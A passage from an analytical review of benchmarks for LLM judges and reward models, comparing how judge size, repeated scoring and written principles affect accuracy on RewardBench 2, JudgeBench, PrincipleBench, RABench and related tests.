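| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which responses are accurate |
| Safety | 450 | A written rubric, applied by GPT-4o and checked by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, checked by hand |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks each response |
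| Ties | 102 | Written by hand, with several correct answers |

The Factuality answer key is the least reliable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced it, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of prompts on which the two models disagreed. A stronger judge would lose a point for catching an error that both models had missed.

Most of these categories measure general quality, and the precise-instruction category comes closest to testing whether a judge applies a clause. The researchers added a constraint to each user question, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and only one of the four responses meets it. The same model wrote all four, and the researchers checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the response worse in other ways. A judge that ignored the constraint and followed its general preferences would therefore score about 25%. The constraint is still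 part of the user's request, whereas PrincipleBench and RABench give the judge a separate principle.

The Safety category is more lopsided toward refusals than it was in the first RewardBench. In every set of four responses, the correct one at least partly declines the request and the other three comply. A judge that always preferred refusals would score close to 100%.

### Prompted judges on JudgeBench

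Tan and colleagues gave every judge the same prompt, instructing it to write its own answer to the question before comparing the two responses. The table shows four groups of models, each with smaller and larger versions from the same developer and generation.

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.3% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
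| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 51.3% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 55.8% | 54.1% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.1% | 43.9% | 69.6% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.9% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 21.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4% | 42.9% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 47.1% |
| o1-mini | 58.4% | 62.2% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 65.7% |
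| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |

The larger judge has the higher total in every group. For Llama 3.1, the only group with published parameter counts, accuracy rises by about 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 8 and 70 billion, and by about 6 between 70 and 405 billion. Accuracy on coding stops improving at 70 billion, and the two largest judges differ there by a single pair. Over the whole range, accuracy rises most in mathematics and least in reasoning (logic puzzles and similar problems).

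Results for single categories are rough. Coding, for example, has only 42 pairs, which gives a standard error of nearly 8 points. As a check, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge category to 770 pairs, and the gap between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 stayed at about 13 points. The table probably understates the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the benchmark consists of questions that GPT-4o often got wrong. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

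Larger judges seem to do better here mostly because they are better at solving the problems themselves. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the problems directly, and overall each model's score as a solver was close to its score as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. Longer reasoning also improved accuracy without any change in model size. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest, a gain almost as large as Llama's between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

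Some of the gains from larger judges come from more consistent verdicts. The share of JudgeLM's verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places fell from 60% at 7 billion parameters to 55% at 13 billion and 38% at 33 billion. Its JudgeBench score rose from 25% at the smallest size to 36% at the largest. When a verdict reverses, one of the two is right, so JudgeLM's accuracy on a single ordering was roughly 55% at each size, ignoring ties. The largest model was therefore hardly better than the smallest at recognising a correct answer.

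### Size by category on RewardBench 2

A more recent paper, *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026), from the evaluation company Composo AI, compares the three tiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as judges. With reasoning mode off, the judge saw one response at a time, wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 10. The GPT-5.4 rows below use the mean of eight such scores. The other rows come from Malik and colleagues, who tested two tiers of Gemini 2.5 as judges, along with many trained reward models.

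| Model | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus | Safety | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judges* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 67.9% | 61.2% | 74.5% | 87.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 68.3% | 80.2% | 92.8% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 92.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 85.2% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 61.9% |
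| *Reward models* | | | | | |
| Built on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74.3% | 61.7% | 90.7% | 89.6% | 44.4% |
| Built on Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 81.3% | 69.9% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 41.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.4% | 73.2% | 96.6% | 92.2% | 46.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.9% | 77.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% | 50.0% |

Accuracy on factuality and mathematics improves with judge size in all four families. Accuracy on Focus and Safety improves in some families and declines in others. For GPT-5.4, most of the gain in factuality comes between nano and mini, and the curve then flattens, while accuracy on mathematics keeps rising.

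Judge size has almost no effect on accuracy in the precise instructions category. The largest difference, between the two Gemini models, is 4.4 points, and a score on 160 prompts has a standard error of nearly 4 points. General good taste helps least in this category, and GPT-5.4 still chose the wrong response more than half the time. Larger models may not be much better at checking constraints on wording, which GPT-4 also struggled with in LLMBar. But the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 66.3%, higher than either Gemini model, so the necessary skill evidently doesn't require a very large model.

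### Trained reward models

Size matters less for reward models than for prompted judges. On JudgeBench, five reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored between 59% and 64%. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model scored 4 points higher than its 7-billion-parameter version, a difference of 14 pairs. Tan and colleagues concluded that training data quality mattered more than size.

They also found that reward models matched much larger general models. Skywork's reward model, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 62.3%, against 40.9% for the same Llama model as a prompted judge. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which requires a judge that compares two responses to be right in both orders. A reward model scores each response separately, so order cannot change its choice and guessing would score 50%. Skywork also trained a judge on the same 8-billion-parameter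 base to compare the two responses directly. It was right in both orders on 53.4% of pairs and reversed itself on 18.9%, so its accuracy on single orderings was 62.9%, almost the same as the reward model's. The training clearly helped, and the judge's lower published score reflects the scoring rule rather than worse accuracy.

Lambert and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of sizes, because each developer trained all the models in its family on the same data. They scored each response by how much direct preference optimisation changed its probability, as in Tao and Li's experiment.

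| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, 7 billion | 97.5% | 56.1% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | 95.8% | 58.3% | 78.2% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5, 7 billion | 53.6% | 69.1% | 74.8% | 90.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 1.5, 14 billion | 57.3% | 70.2% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 69.8% |
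| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 62.3% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 85.5% | 68.2% |

With ten times as many parameters, Tulu 2 scored about 4 points higher overall, mostly because of Safety, while Qwen 1.5 did not improve. The Qwen models did better on the misleading pairs of Chat Hard than on ordinary chat, where they were not far above chance. As with SOLAR on RM-Bench, this is probably because they tend to choose plain answers, which raises their scores on LLMBar and lowers them on Chat. The largest Qwen model scored higher on Chat and lower on Chat Hard than the smallest, a change that the total score doesn't show. This would happen if the larger model's preferences were closer to the usual ones.

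Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on a fixed mixture of data. The average score rose from 72.8% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 76.1% with the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 68.2% to 72.2% for Tulu 3 models of the same sizes. They tried more training settings at the smaller size and reported the best result for each, which may have narrowed the gap. Whether the starting model had already been trained as an assistant mattered more than its size. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reward models scored 64.9% when built on the pretrained version and 72.8% when built on the assistant version.

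A difference of a few points on such a benchmark may also have little effect on the finished policy. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Among the reward models that shared the policy's origins and training prompts, those scoring between 49.8% and 68.7% produced policies of about equal quality. Three reward models with higher scores, up to 72.9%, produced clearly worse policies, apparently because they were built on a different model from the policy. Benchmark scores predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of 16 finished responses much better than they predicted the quality of the trained policy.

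### Adding a criterion and averaging eight scores

Lail mainly studied how to make a judge more accurate without training it. The standard prompt instructs the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Lail added a sentence to this prompt for each category. The mathematics sentence instructs the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. The sentence for precise instructions instructs it to focus on whether the response satisfies "every explicit constraint and formatting requirement". Lail fixed the sentences before running any experiments, so they could not be tuned to the results.

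With a single score per response, the full GPT-5.4 was 71.7% accurate over the five categories other than Ties. Adding the criterion raised accuracy by 3.0 points, to 74.7%. Averaging eight scores instead raised it by 9.8 points, to 81.5%, and doing both raised it to 83.6%.

| Judge | One score | Mean of eight scores | Mean of eight, with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | not tested |
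| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |

Averaging repeated scores cut the gap between the largest and smallest judges from 19 points to 10. Eight scores from the mini version were more accurate than one from the full model and cost only 1.2 times as much. A good part of a small judge's disadvantage is therefore noise that repeated scoring removes, just as swapping the order of the responses removed some of PaLM 2 XS's position bias. Some of the disadvantage remains, since even with eight scores, nano and the full model picked different winners on about 30% of prompts.

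The large gain from averaging depends partly on how Lail treats ties. A judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 will often give two responses the same score, and Lail counts every tie as an error. Averaging eight scores cut the number of ties from 353 to 77 out of about 1,730 prompts. Malik and colleagues award half a point when the correct response shares first place with one other. If all of Lail's ties were of this kind, that rule would raise the single-score result to about 82% and the eight-score result to about 84%, a gain of only 2 points. Some ties must have involved more responses or excluded the correct one, so the gain under that rule is probably between 2 and 10 points. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) avoids the problem by showing the judge all four responses in shuffled order and asking it to choose the best.

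### What a small gain from a criterion can mean

A 3-point gain could mean that the judge already shares the criterion, or that it reads the criterion but makes little use of it. Both would produce the same overall figure, but the differences between categories suggest which explanation applies where.

| Category | One score | One score, with criterion | Eight scores | Eight scores, with criterion |
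|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.4% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| Focus | 70.1% | 72.3% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Safety | 87.3% | 90.6% | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Mathematics | 61.2% | 73.2% | 74.9% | 79.2% |
| Precise instructions | 34.0% | 32.1% | 44.7% | 48.8% |

In Factuality and Focus, the added criterion probably gives the judge nothing new to apply, because the standard prompt already mentions accuracy and relevance, and almost any judge prefers a true, relevant answer to a false or irrelevant one. These categories also contain few conflict pairs, so a criterion could gain little even if the judge followed it perfectly. The Safety gain is not good evidence of clause tracking either, because the added sentence favours refusals and the correct response in that category always declines.

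For precise instructions, by contrast, accuracy has plenty of room to improve. The standard prompt does not mention constraints, and the added sentence names exactly what decides the answer. Yet accuracy didn't rise at all with one score, and it rose by 4 points with eight, or about six prompts out of 159. Either the judge gives the criterion too little weight or it cannot tell which response meets the constraint, and Lail's data don't separate the two. Asking the judge only whether each response meets the constraint, as OpenAI's rule graders do, would be a simple way to separate them. If the judge answered correctly but still gave the highest score to a response that violates the constraint, it would be failing to use the criterion.

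The mathematics criterion raised accuracy by 12 points with a single score but by only 4 with the average of eight. This could happen if the criterion widened the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, because a wider gap breaks ties that averaging would also break. The criterion may also have led the judge to check the steps in its short explanation.

Lail did not test how an irrelevant criterion affects accuracy. Lail did run such a control for another technique, which put an already scored example in the prompt. An example from a different category raised accuracy as much as a good example from the same category, so the extra text probably helped for reasons unrelated to the subject. Lail also matched each criterion to the category of the prompt, while Bai and colleagues drew their principles at random. In training, many principles have little to do with the question at hand,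 so a stated principle might add even less to general accuracy than the criteria did in Lail's test.

With eight scores, mini gained 2.3 points from the criteria and the full model gained 2.1, so the benefit did not visibly grow with judge size between these two tiers. Nano would have been a better test, but Lail did not give it the criteria.

### Which benchmarks still separate judges

RewardBench separates strong judges only in some categories. The seven highest-ranked reward models in the 2024 paper all scored about 97% or more on Chat, and the best Reasoning score was 97.3%, from a model with 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of the mathematics pairs, since developers often train reward models on the dataset the pairs came from. The best score on Chat Hard was then 76.8%, which a Qwen 3 judge with 4 billion parameters matched in reasoning mode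 by 2025. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training, so the benchmark's ranking of the top models was already no longer useful.

The highest score that Tan and colleagues report on JudgeBench is 80.9%, by o3-mini, which judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. Newer judges are much stronger at mathematics and programming and would probably score higher, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The benchmark is also small, so two judges with the same true accuracy of around 80% can easily score 4 or 5 points apart by chance. It should still separate small judges from large ones.

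Scores on RewardBench 2 are further from 100%, but the published ones are not all averaged the same way. The highest in the 2025 paper is 84.1%, from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1, whose developers had used much larger judges to help label its training data. Lail's 83.6% is not directly comparable, because Lail pools all the prompts, while Malik and colleagues give each category equal weight. With equal weights over the five categories that Lail used, GPT-5.4 scores 78.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.2% and the Skywork model 84.7%. Equal weighting lowers Lail's figure because the judge does worst on precise instructions, which make up only 9% of the prompts.

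That category has the most room for improvement and is the most relevant to whether judges apply clauses, but it has only 160 prompts. If two judges each get about half of them right, their scores would have to differ by roughly 10 percentage points for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance.

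## Judges that are handed a written principle

In training, a judge receives its principle separately from the user's request. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 also supply the principle separately, and it determines which response is right. In this section, size means parameter count if the developer has published it, and product tier otherwise.

### PrincipleBench

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to accompany RLBFF, NVIDIA's method for training on yes-or-no feedback. In an earlier NVIDIA project, three people had marked each response for seven faults, including incorrect information, repetition and the wrong language. Wang and colleagues obtained these unreleased marks and turned each fault into a short principle, such as "avoidance of repetition" or "language compliance". The marks on which all three people agreed yielded 487 pairs, which cover general questions, science, code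 in 14 programming languages and conversations in 13 natural languages.

The nine judges tested included a model with 8 billion parameters from *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which was trained to accept any principle in its prompt. Judges that read both responses together had to pick the right one in both orders to be counted as correct, while the others scored each response separately.

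| Judge | Parameters | Reads the principle | Reads responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Principles, one-token answer | 70 billion | yes | separately | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | no | separately | 89.7% |
| Plain reward model | 70 billion | no | separately | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | no | separately | 87.5% |
| Flexible Principles, with reasoning | 32 billion | yes | separately | 83.8% |
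| Nemotron-Super-GenRM | 49 billion | no | together | 82.1% |
| RM-R1 | 32 billion | no | together | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything | 8 billion | yes | together | 73.5% |
| R3 | 14 billion | yes | together | 67.2% |

Wang and colleagues developed the two Flexible Principles judges. The better one answers yes or no to whether a response satisfies the principle, and scores the response as log P(Yes) − log P(No). The plain reward model, which learned from human choices between the same responses and never sees a principle, was only 2.1 points less accurate, with 436 pairs right compared with 446.

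A clause-blind judge can therefore do very well on PrincipleBench, even though its answer key comes from people. This is probably because all seven principles describe qualities that nearly everyone wants in a response. The plain model got 51 pairs wrong, so the principle conflicts with the model's generic preference in at most about a tenth of the pairs, and some of the 51 errors will be ordinary mistakes.

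On average, the nine judges were least accurate on language compliance (72%) and most accurate on avoidance of repetition (87%). Conflict pairs are also most likely for language compliance, because an excellent answer in English is useless to someone who asked for Korean. RewardAnything got 21 of the 24 language pairs right, while the two Nemotron reward models, with almost nine times as many parameters, got 16 each. However, the plain reward model got 20, and R3, which also reads principles, got 10. With so few pairs, this is only weak evidence that a small judge that reads the principle can beat a large one that doesn't.

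On facts and relevance, RewardAnything was far behind the 70-billion-parameter models, scoring about 62% on each. Part of the gap comes from the stricter scoring rule. On JudgeBench, it chose correctly on 77.1% of pairs when the right response came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders on 62.6% of pairs, so its choice changed with the order on 17%. If its choice changed as often on PrincipleBench, its accuracy on single orderings would be about 82%, still below that of every 70-billion-parameter model.

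The reasoning version of Flexible Principles did worse than the one-token version, which is surprising because the reasoning version did better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models concentrate on correctness, which their training rewarded, and neglect qualities such as concision. That fits the reasoning version doing 18 points worse on repetition, but not its doing 5 points worse on accuracy. Scoring each response after a separate chain of reasoning may also add noise, because the reasoning can push P(Yes) close to 1 for both responses. The reasoning version is also less than half the size of the one-token version.

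### What a principle adds at 8 and 70 billion parameters

The PrincipleBench results don't include any family of judges at two sizes. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of their one-token judge but tested it only on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. At each size they also trained a plain reward model on the same prompts and responses, so readers can see how much the principle adds to a small model and to a large one.

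| Model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | Pull of style (b) | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, plain | 82.9% | 73.9% | 56.6% | 0.39 | 62.9% |
| 8 billion, with principle | 80.2% | 73.7% | 63.7% | 0.25 | 64.0% |
| 70 billion, plain | 89.2% | 82.0% | 64.2% | 0.44 | 68.9% |
| 70 billion, with principle | 85.5% | 84.9% | 80.5% | 0.10 | 76.3% |

Here b is the same estimate as in the earlier RM-Bench table. Without a principle, style influences the large model at least as much as the small one. With a principle about accuracy or correctness, b falls by about a third at 8 billion parameters and by about three quarters at 70 billion. Accuracy on normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, hardly changes at either size. The gain on hard pairs must therefore come mostly from the judge ignoring style, which the larger judge does much better.

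These figures are probably the paper's best evidence that larger judges make more use of a principle, but the models differ in more than size and access to a principle. The large model starts from Llama 3.3 and the small one from Llama 3.1, so their post-training also differs. The plain models learned from people's choices, while the principle-reading models learned from yes-or-no verdicts on about 33,000 principles that DeepSeek-V3 had extracted from written feedback. Some of the improvement may come from those labels rather than from the principle in the prompt.

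As a control, Wang and colleagues gave the large model "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question. It still scored 79.6% on the hard RM-Bench pairs, so this single clause was responsible for nearly all of the effect. JudgeBench accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, but this is weak evidence that the exact principle matters. The principle that had worked better on the JudgeBench logic puzzles was "ethical compliance", and it is hard to see how a judge could solve a logic puzzle by applying that clause. The difference was also only five pairs out of 98.

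### RABench

The principles in RABench are much more specific. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 by hand, each about content, structure, tone, logic or style, and set aside 50 for the benchmark. One requires "gentle teasing about the user's queries". In the paper's example, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. One response refuses seriously and suggests saving up or buying a used console, while the other jokes about "alternative acquisition strategies" before offering legal ones. Most judges without a principle would probably prefer the serious refusal, but the joking response is the correct choice under this principle.

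RewardAnything followed the clause despite a strong generic preference to the contrary, giving the joking response 4 out of 5 and the sober refusal 1. It gave 2 to a playful response that went on to list tools for prying open a console, but its final ranking contradicted the scores by putting that response last.

To build the benchmark, Yu and colleagues took requests from RewardBench and had ten language models answer each one while trying to follow a principle. Four large models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm searched each model's ranking for the longest sequence of responses whose order matched at least three of the four rankings. It added any leftover responses in the order given by the ranking that contained the sequence, so part of the answer key can come from one model's ranking alone.

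Two people checked every list and kept only those both considered valid, which left 1,002 lists, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. They agreed on 89% of lists, but chance agreement would have been about 74% because they accepted most lists.

The table shows how often each judge ordered a pair of responses as the answer key does. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Parameters | Content | Logic | Tone | Style | Structure | Overall | Overall, from rank correlation |
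|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | unpublished | 86.0 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 8 billion | 84.2 | 82.0 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 82.8 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 65.0 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX reward model | 8 billion | 75.7 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
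| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 74.7 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 70.7 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 76.5 |
| GRM reward model | 3 billion | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | unpublished | 64.3 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 8 billion | 63.3 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Principles about structure were the hardest on average and those about tone the easiest, but the difference was under 4 points. For the two best judges, the categories were nearly equal in difficulty, apart from GPT-4.1's lead on content.

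The last column is calculated from Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that the paper also reports. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties accuracy should equal (1 + τ) / 2. For most judges the two columns agree closely, but the reported accuracy is 5 points lower than τ implies for Qwen3-8B and 7 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most likely, these judges sometimes failed to produce a usable ranking, and those failures counted as errors in the accuracy but were left out of τ. When Qwen3-8B gave a usable ranking, it probably ordered about 76% of pairs correctly.

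Clause-blind judging is less accurate here than on PrincipleBench, but still well above chance. The three reward models, each of which had learned one fixed preference, scored between 63% and 71%. A version of RewardAnything that Yu and colleagues trained without any principles reached 67.4%. The models in the study range from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4.1, and a very weak model's response is often worse under any principle, so a judge can often choose correctly from general quality alone. The principle conflicts with FsfairX's preference in up to 29% of the pairs, almost three times the share that the plain reward model got wrong on PrincipleBench.

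GPT-4.1 nano did no better than these clause-blind models, even though its prompt included the principle. Excluding its invalid rankings, Qwen3-8B scored about 5 points higher than FsfairX. A prompted model with 8 billion parameters can therefore apply some of these clauses, but its accuracy is still much closer to that of a clause-blind judge than to that of a perfect one.

### An 8-billion-parameter model next to GPT-4.1

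RewardAnything came within 0.6 points of GPT-4.1, and Yu and colleagues describe the two as comparable at following principles. They trained RewardAnything from Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning on about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. The lists used requests from a different dataset and the other 150 principles, so the model had not seen the benchmark's principles. It received a reward for rankings and scores close to the answer key and a smaller one for correct formatting.

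The same four large models, using the same procedure, produced both RewardAnything's training labels and the benchmark's answer key. RewardAnything was therefore trained to predict the judgments of the panel it was later scored against. The researchers also wrote both the training and test principles, in the same five categories. Two people checked the test and removed lists with bad rankings, but this could not remove a preference shared by all four models unless the checkers happened to disagree with it.

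GPT-4.1 also had an advantage, as one of the four panel models, but it disagreed with the key on more than one pair in six. This suggests that the key is noisy and that no judge could score much above 85% or 90%. Two judges near that ceiling can get similar scores even if one is better. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn to imitate a panel of much larger models on unfamiliar principles, but weaker evidence that it judges as well as GPT-4.1 by human standards.

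Some support comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues did not build. They reported that RewardAnything scored 86.4% on it with a principle that put correctness before presentation. Wang and colleagues recalculated the figure as 83.1%, because the original had averaged over all prompts instead of over the four subjects. GPT-4.1 scored 77.4% with the same principle. Most of RewardAnything's lead was in mathematics (90.3% versus 68.1%), where writing out its reasoning must have helped, and it trailed GPT-4.1 by 2.8 points on chat. RewardAnything did much worse on JudgeBench and PrincipleBench, but Wang and colleagues did not run GPT-4.1 on PrincipleBench, so the two models can't be compared directly on human labels.

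Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.3% to 81.9%. With invalid rankings left out, accuracy rose from about 76.5% to 82.6%, so some of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format.

The training method also mattered. When Yu and colleagues used the same data for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example answers, accuracy fell to 62.3%, lower than before any training. The model trained with their original method dropped to 73.9% when it judged without writing out its reasoning. On this benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter judge could thus score anywhere from the level of a judge that ignores the principle to that of GPT-4.1.

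Yu and colleagues trained only one size of judge, so their results can't locate the size threshold, but they do show it is at most 8 billion parameters for a 2025 model following new one-sentence principles about style and tone after a small amount of training. Kundu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that principles about the good of humanity worked only at 175 billion parameters. The difference is partly due to the principles, which in RABench concern visible features of a response, and partly due to two years of better pretraining.

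### Several policies at once

Real constitutions contain many clauses, and a judge may have to apply all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) comes close to this situation. It evaluates two models that classify text according to policies the developer puts in the prompt. OpenAI further trained its general gpt-oss models to reason from a given policy. According to the model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active for each token, and the smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active.

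In the main test, a model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if its labels were right for all of them. OpenAI also ran two public content moderation tests, scored by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Model | All policies right | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
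| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (without the extra training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Without the extra training, the larger model was 0.4 points better than the smaller one at applying several policies. With it, the gap was 2.7 points, because the training added 13.8 points to the larger model and 11.5 to the smaller one. The smaller model then did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking, a much stronger model in general. OpenAI called that result especially surprising given how small the two models are.

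The all-or-nothing score makes small differences in per-policy accuracy look large. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, the 46.3% would correspond to 85.7% accuracy on each policy, the 43.6% to 84.7%, and the scores of the two untrained models to about 80%. The size effect would be one point per policy and the training effect five or six. With ten policies, both differences would be smaller.

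OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or texts, so the 2.7-point gap may be chance. It also doesn't report the share of texts that break no policy. If that share is large, a model that labelled every text as acceptable would get a good part of the 46% without using the policies. The policies are OpenAI's own, so the safeguard models may have been trained on similar ones, which would give them an advantage over gpt-5-thinking that has little to do with how well they apply new policies.

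The two public tests are closer to general harm detection, and models differ little on them. On ToxicChat, the smaller safeguard model scored slightly higher than the larger one. In OpenAI's experience, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat these models when they reason directly from a policy. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given, so a verdict may rest on a policy the model made up.

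Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by showing the judge one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this method for its main results and has the judge read the whole rubric at once as an alternative. The usual argument for separate judging comes from research on the halo effect, the tendency of human raters to let one strong impression influence their other marks. There is evidence of something similar in language models. Separate judging requires one call per criterion, which becomes expensive with a long constitution and hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

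### Judging by a constitution without an answer key

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a constitution of eight to twelve criteria and asked for a separate verdict on each. The constitutions describe kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, an environmental philosophy. Chang and colleagues think reasonable judges can disagree about such things, so the paper has no correct answers against which to measure accuracy. It measured consistency by showing pairs in both orders and by looking for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

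Five judges from the small commercial tiers first compared the responses immediately, then used a scaffold in which they wrote notes on each response separately before comparing them. In the table, order bias is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same position in both orders.

| Judge | Order bias, immediate | Order bias, with notes | Cycles, immediate | Cycles, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
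| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 28% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 19% | 7% | 3% |

A judge that guessed would have an order bias of 50% and a cycle rate of 25%. In the immediate comparison, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano had order biases close to 50%. On the pairs where they chose the same position both times, Claude 3 Haiku nearly always chose the second and GPT-4.1 nano the first, so judges of a similar tier can have opposite biases.

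Chang and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as the larger counterparts of these two and find it unsurprising that they are less biased. However, neither developer has published the models' sizes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a newer generation than Claude 3 Haiku. In this experiment, having the judge write notes first reduced order bias about as much as using a stronger judge, but did not eliminate it. Chang and colleagues still counted a pair as a tie whenever the judge's two choices conflicted.

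Two judges can be equally consistent and still interpret the same constitution differently. Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge kindness while playing 20 historical figures. The judgments varied along a line from secular figures, such as Lenin and Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis, although the model and its size stayed the same. In constitutional training, changing the judge's system prompt could therefore change how it interprets a clause without changing its capability.

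Seven people, including some of the researchers, also judged responses for kindness. Chang and colleagues turned each judge's choices into a set of trust scores for eight models and measured how far apart the sets were. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so they concluded that models approximate people about as well as people approximate each other. But the average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, so in this small sample the models were slightly closer to a typical person than another person was. The eight models were all large and recent, and the comparison included none of the five small-tier judges.

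### Reversing the principle

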